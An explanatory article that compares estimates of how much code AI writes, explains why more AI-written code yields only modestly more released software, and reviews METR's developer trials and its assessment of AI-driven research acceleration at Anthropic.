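One developer in five wrote no code without AI, but only about 22% had agents generate more than 80% of their code. That share was 42% among developers who mainly used OpenAI's Codex, 32% for Anthropic's Claude Code and 28% for the coding tool Cursor. The tool may not cause the difference, because developers who already rely on agents may prefer Codex. JetBrains suggests that advanced users chose Codex for its higher usage limits.

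The share also varies by programming language. Developers who mainly use Go, JavaScript or TypeScript reported that agents generated 54% to 55% of their code, while those who mainly use Java or Python reported 48% to 51%. Developers who work in C and C++, which are often used for operating systems and devices, wrote 38% of their code by hand. An estimate based only on Python, such as the one in *Science*, could therefore be too low for web developers and too high for people who program devices.

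JetBrains sells programming tools, including AI tools, and its customers could easily be overrepresented in its survey. The company adjusted the results for this, and for region, employment and programming language. The adjustment cannot correct for developers who misjudge their own use of AI.

### Which figure fits which question

The main estimates differ in what they count and when, so each is useful for a different question:

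| Source and figure | Period | What it counts | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, 46% | February 2023 | Code by users of Copilot | How much did users of one tool rely on it? |
| Daniotti and colleagues, 29% | End of 2024 | New Python functions by US developers in public projects | How far had AI spread in open-source Python? |
| Sonar, 42% | Late 2025 | Code that AI generated or assisted with | How much code does AI play any part in? |
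| Reock, 27.4% | Early 2026 | Merged code that developers attribute to AI | How much AI-written code do developers think their teams keep? |
| JetBrains, 47% | Mid-2026 | Code that agents generated fully | How much programming do developers hand over? |
| Google, 75% | April 2026 | New code at one company | How far has a company with its own AI models gone? |
| Anthropic, over 90% | September 2026 | "Code contributions" at one company | How far has a company that specializes in AI gone? |

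None of these figures is an estimate of AI's share of all the world's code. Such an estimate would require data on private projects in many languages and countries, weighted by how much code each group of programmers produces.

DX reported 27.4% and JetBrains 47%, though the surveys were only a few months apart and both relied on developers' answers. Part of the gap may be real growth in the use of agents during the spring. DX also asked about merged code, while JetBrains asked about code that developers had produced. If a developer has an agent write three versions of a feature and merges only one, the other two can count in JetBrains' survey but not in DX's. The ranges in JetBrains' questions probably inflated its average by a few points, and the two companies surveyed different groups.

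The estimates can rank groups of developers in opposite orders. In the *Science* study, newcomers used AI more than experienced developers. JetBrains found that about a quarter of senior developers had agents write more than 80% of their code. The fraction was smaller among juniors, who more often wrote code themselves with AI's help. Both findings could be right. If a junior developer copies a function from a chatbot and adapts it, the classifier may count it as AI-written, while she tells JetBrains that she wrote it with some assistance.

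China had the lowest share of the six countries in the *Science* study, but in 2026 JetBrains found that developers in China, Japan and South Korea were about twice as likely as Europeans to have agents write more than 80% of their code. AI use in China may have grown in the year and a half between the two sets of data. Johannes Wachs, who worked on the *Science* study, said in its press release that Chinese models such as DeepSeek might close the gap quickly. The study may also have missed some of China's earlier AI use, because many Chinese programmers share their code on Gitee, a domestic alternative to GitHub.

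## From more AI-written code to more software

By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, but people there may still do most of the work of making software. That work also includes deciding what to build, reviewing and testing the code, and releasing the result to users. If AI speeds up only the writing, the other stages limit how much sooner a team can finish.

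### Why faster writing speeds up the whole job so little

Suppose a new feature takes a team ten working days, three of which go into writing code. An AI tool then makes the writing ten times as fast. The writing now takes 0.3 days and everything else still takes seven, so the feature takes 7.3 days and the team works about 1.4 times as fast as before (10 / 7.3). In general, if writing makes up a share f of the job and becomes s times as fast:

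overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose a team takes ten days to build a feature and spends three of them writing code. If AI wrote all the code instantly, people would still have seven days of other work, so the team would be only about 1.43 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

AI can affect the other stages too. If reviewing unfamiliar AI-written code adds a day, the feature takes 8.3 days and the speedup falls to 1.2. If AI instead halves the time for everything except writing code, the feature takes 3.8 days and the speedup rises to 2.6.

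A team can also use the time it saves to produce more code, so the amount of code may grow much faster than the number of finished products.

### More than 100,000 developers on GitHub

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied how much of the extra code reaches users. They combined the public activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with Microsoft's internal records of who used Copilot, and compared three generations of tools:

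- Autocomplete suggests code while the developer types.
- Interactive agents edit files and run programs while the developer watches and approves the changes.
- Autonomous agents take on a whole task and return with a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes for others to review before they merge it.

Developers often try a new tool when they are about to do a lot of coding, so comparing their output before and after adoption would overstate the tool's effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a similarly active developer who had made a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many developers who appeared not to use AI in the same year may have used it without leaving a public trace. When they applied the method to two products that do not use AI, they found very small effects, which suggests that the matching removed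 most of the bias.

Commits rose by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% once developers also had interactive agents and 180% with all three generations. But the increase shrank at each stage between writing code and releasing software:

| What the researchers counted | Output after adopting all three generations, as a multiple of the level before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
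| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code but made only 30% more releases, which are packaged versions of a program for people to use.

The researchers explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and people put in the same effort as before, the next stage's output grows by a factor of:

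(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here θ measures how strongly the stage depends on the earlier stage's output, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily that output can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so code is a poor replacement for the effort of reviewing it. If θ were 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, twice as much code would raise the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount by only 26%. Actual gains can be larger, because developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it.

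The 180% is an average of individual developers' percentage increases, not the increase in their combined output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but their combined output grows by only 11%. As in this example, the effects were larger for less active developers. The figure for releases also comes from a much smaller group, because it can be calculated only for developers who had made a release in the weeks before they adopted the tool.

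Data from the Apple, Google and Chrome app stores and the software download site SourceForge show a similar pattern. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of them had almost no users. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. The data can't separate these explanations and don't cover software that companies write for their own use.

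### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company where AI-written changes became the norm. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told the engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year.

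The company met its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. At that share, output per developer would have grown tenfold, not doubled, if people had still written as much themselves as before.

AI may not have caused all of the increase. To estimate its effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 and reached all developers at once. Better models or automated reviewers could have caused it, but so could changes unrelated to AI. The researchers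 conclude that AI raised output by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.09.

Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but that may be because productive people use AI more. Two stricter statistical methods put the average effect of starting to use AI at 14% and 18%, too small to rule out chance. The researchers think the effect grows with use and that these methods understate it.

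Engineers do not appear to have split their work into smaller pieces, although a public target gives them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance did. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the effect could be due to chance. Monthly spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

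The company had favorable conditions, including no limits on AI spending, so He and colleagues advise treating their results as an upper bound for the industry.

### METR's randomized trial and why it became hard to repeat

Developers in both studies chose whether to use AI. METR avoided this problem in a trial from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

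The result surprised many people and is still widely quoted, but it applies to the tools of early 2025 and to developers working on projects they knew well. The weak result that He et al. found for older projects is consistent with it.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so the raw data do not prove that AI saved time.

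METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger:

- Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made more people refuse.
- Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI.
- Some participants worked on other things while an agent was running, so they could not say how long each task had taken.
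- Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. One finished none of those tasks.

One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. If half of a developer's tasks were like that and AI made no difference to the rest, AI would cut her total working time by 45%. But if she submitted only the other half, the trial would show no effect.

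According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the new data suggest that recent models meaningfully speed up developers. That conclusion depends more on which developers and tasks dropped out of the trial than on the measured times. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and trials in which everyone does the same tasks.

### Whether the extra code is good enough

A March 2026 analysis, linked from METR's report, found that the people who maintain software projects would not merge many of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench's automated tests. Maintainers are stricter than the tests because they will have to understand the code and build on it later. A high SWE-bench score therefore overstates how much of a model's work a project could use without revision.

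At the company that doubled its output, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results make a sudden drop in quality unlikely, but reversals mostly happen when somebody notices a fault quickly. A security flaw can go unnoticed for years, and hard-to-maintain code may cause trouble only when someone needs to change it.

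People also examined the code less closely as its volume grew. The number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half:

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author. The company kept up by sending more of its code to automated reviewers and, near the end of the study, letting AI approve some changes. Looking only at merged pull requests would not have revealed this shift toward automated review.

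Other research on quality is mixed. He and colleagues cite an earlier study, also led by He, of open-source projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor, which found that work sped up in the short term but the code became more complex. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers who took over code written with AI's help found it no harder to maintain than code written without it.

Automated review can catch some of what people miss. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay about how Claude contributes to its own development, describes a test on the company's past code. An AI review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website. All of these bugs had got past the company's existing checks. The essay does not give the number of false alarms, which take up reviewers' time.

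According to the same essay, many Anthropic employees think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. These employees are informed, but they are judging their employer's main product.

### Eight times or 45 times as much code at Anthropic

Anthropic has published two different figures for how much code its engineers produce. Its essay reports that the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its October 2026 securities filing puts daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level.

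Both use 2024 as the baseline, although the essay's introduction measures the 8-times figure against 2021–2025. The clearer baseline is 2024, because output per engineer was steady until then and started to climb in 2025.

The essay describes a typical engineer, while the filing's figure seems to be an average, which a few people running many agents can raise a lot. If nine engineers merged 8 times as much code as before and a tenth engineer merged 378 times as much, the typical figure would be 8 and the average would be 45. "Contributed" code may also include changes that the company never merged. If both figures measured the same thing, output per engineer would have grown more than fivefold from one quarter to the next. Newer models and larger teams of agents may have caused part of the difference.

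The 45-fold figure also fits poorly with a code share of 90%. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of the code, the remaining 10% would be 4.5 times as much as an engineer produced in 2024, when AI wrote very little of it. Engineers who now mainly direct and review agents are unlikely to type that much. For them to write only as much as in 2024, Claude's share would have to be about 98%. "Over 90%" is consistent with 98%, but the two figures may also count different things.

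Neither figure measures productivity. Anthropic calls the 8-times figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain," because it counts lines regardless of their quality. Some of the code is for work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error, a job the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but without AI the company would probably have used that person's time for something more important.

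In March 2026, 130 of Anthropic's research staff estimated how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with working without any AI. The median estimate was about 4 times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) argued that that report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and question wording. METR's own research has also shown that people judge such speedups poorly.

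### How much AI speeds up AI research

Writing code is only part of AI research, so the share of research that Claude leads is a better measure of automation than the share of code it writes. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, which may overstate or understate Claude's role.

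If people spent no time on that 26% of the work and did the rest as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time and experiments have to wait for computing power.

METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, looking for a more direct answer. Anthropic gave it internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staff numbers, and let it interview roughly 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

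*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

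Accounts of the report differ on which earlier period "twice as fast" is measured against. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares the year to October 2026 with the previous 12 months, while *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025.

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic says the information could help other AI developers move faster. The public can see an index of benchmark results that points to a doubling, but not METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of it.

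METR does not accept payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It was also willing to contradict Anthropic. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version. In a separate review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

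A doubling sounds small next to 45 times as much code. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, argues that it implies a much larger speedup of the researchers themselves:

1. Models improve because of better methods and more computing power for training. If the computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
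2. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that both matter equally, so that progress on methods grows with the square root of the researchers' work.
3. Researchers therefore have to work 4 to 9 times as fast (2² to 3²).

She raises this to about 10 times because the easiest improvements run out sooner when progress speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speedup, about 12 times, but such self-reports are weak evidence. Her result also depends heavily on the second step. If researchers' work counted for two thirds and computing power for one third, the range would be about 3 to 5 times instead of 4 to 9.
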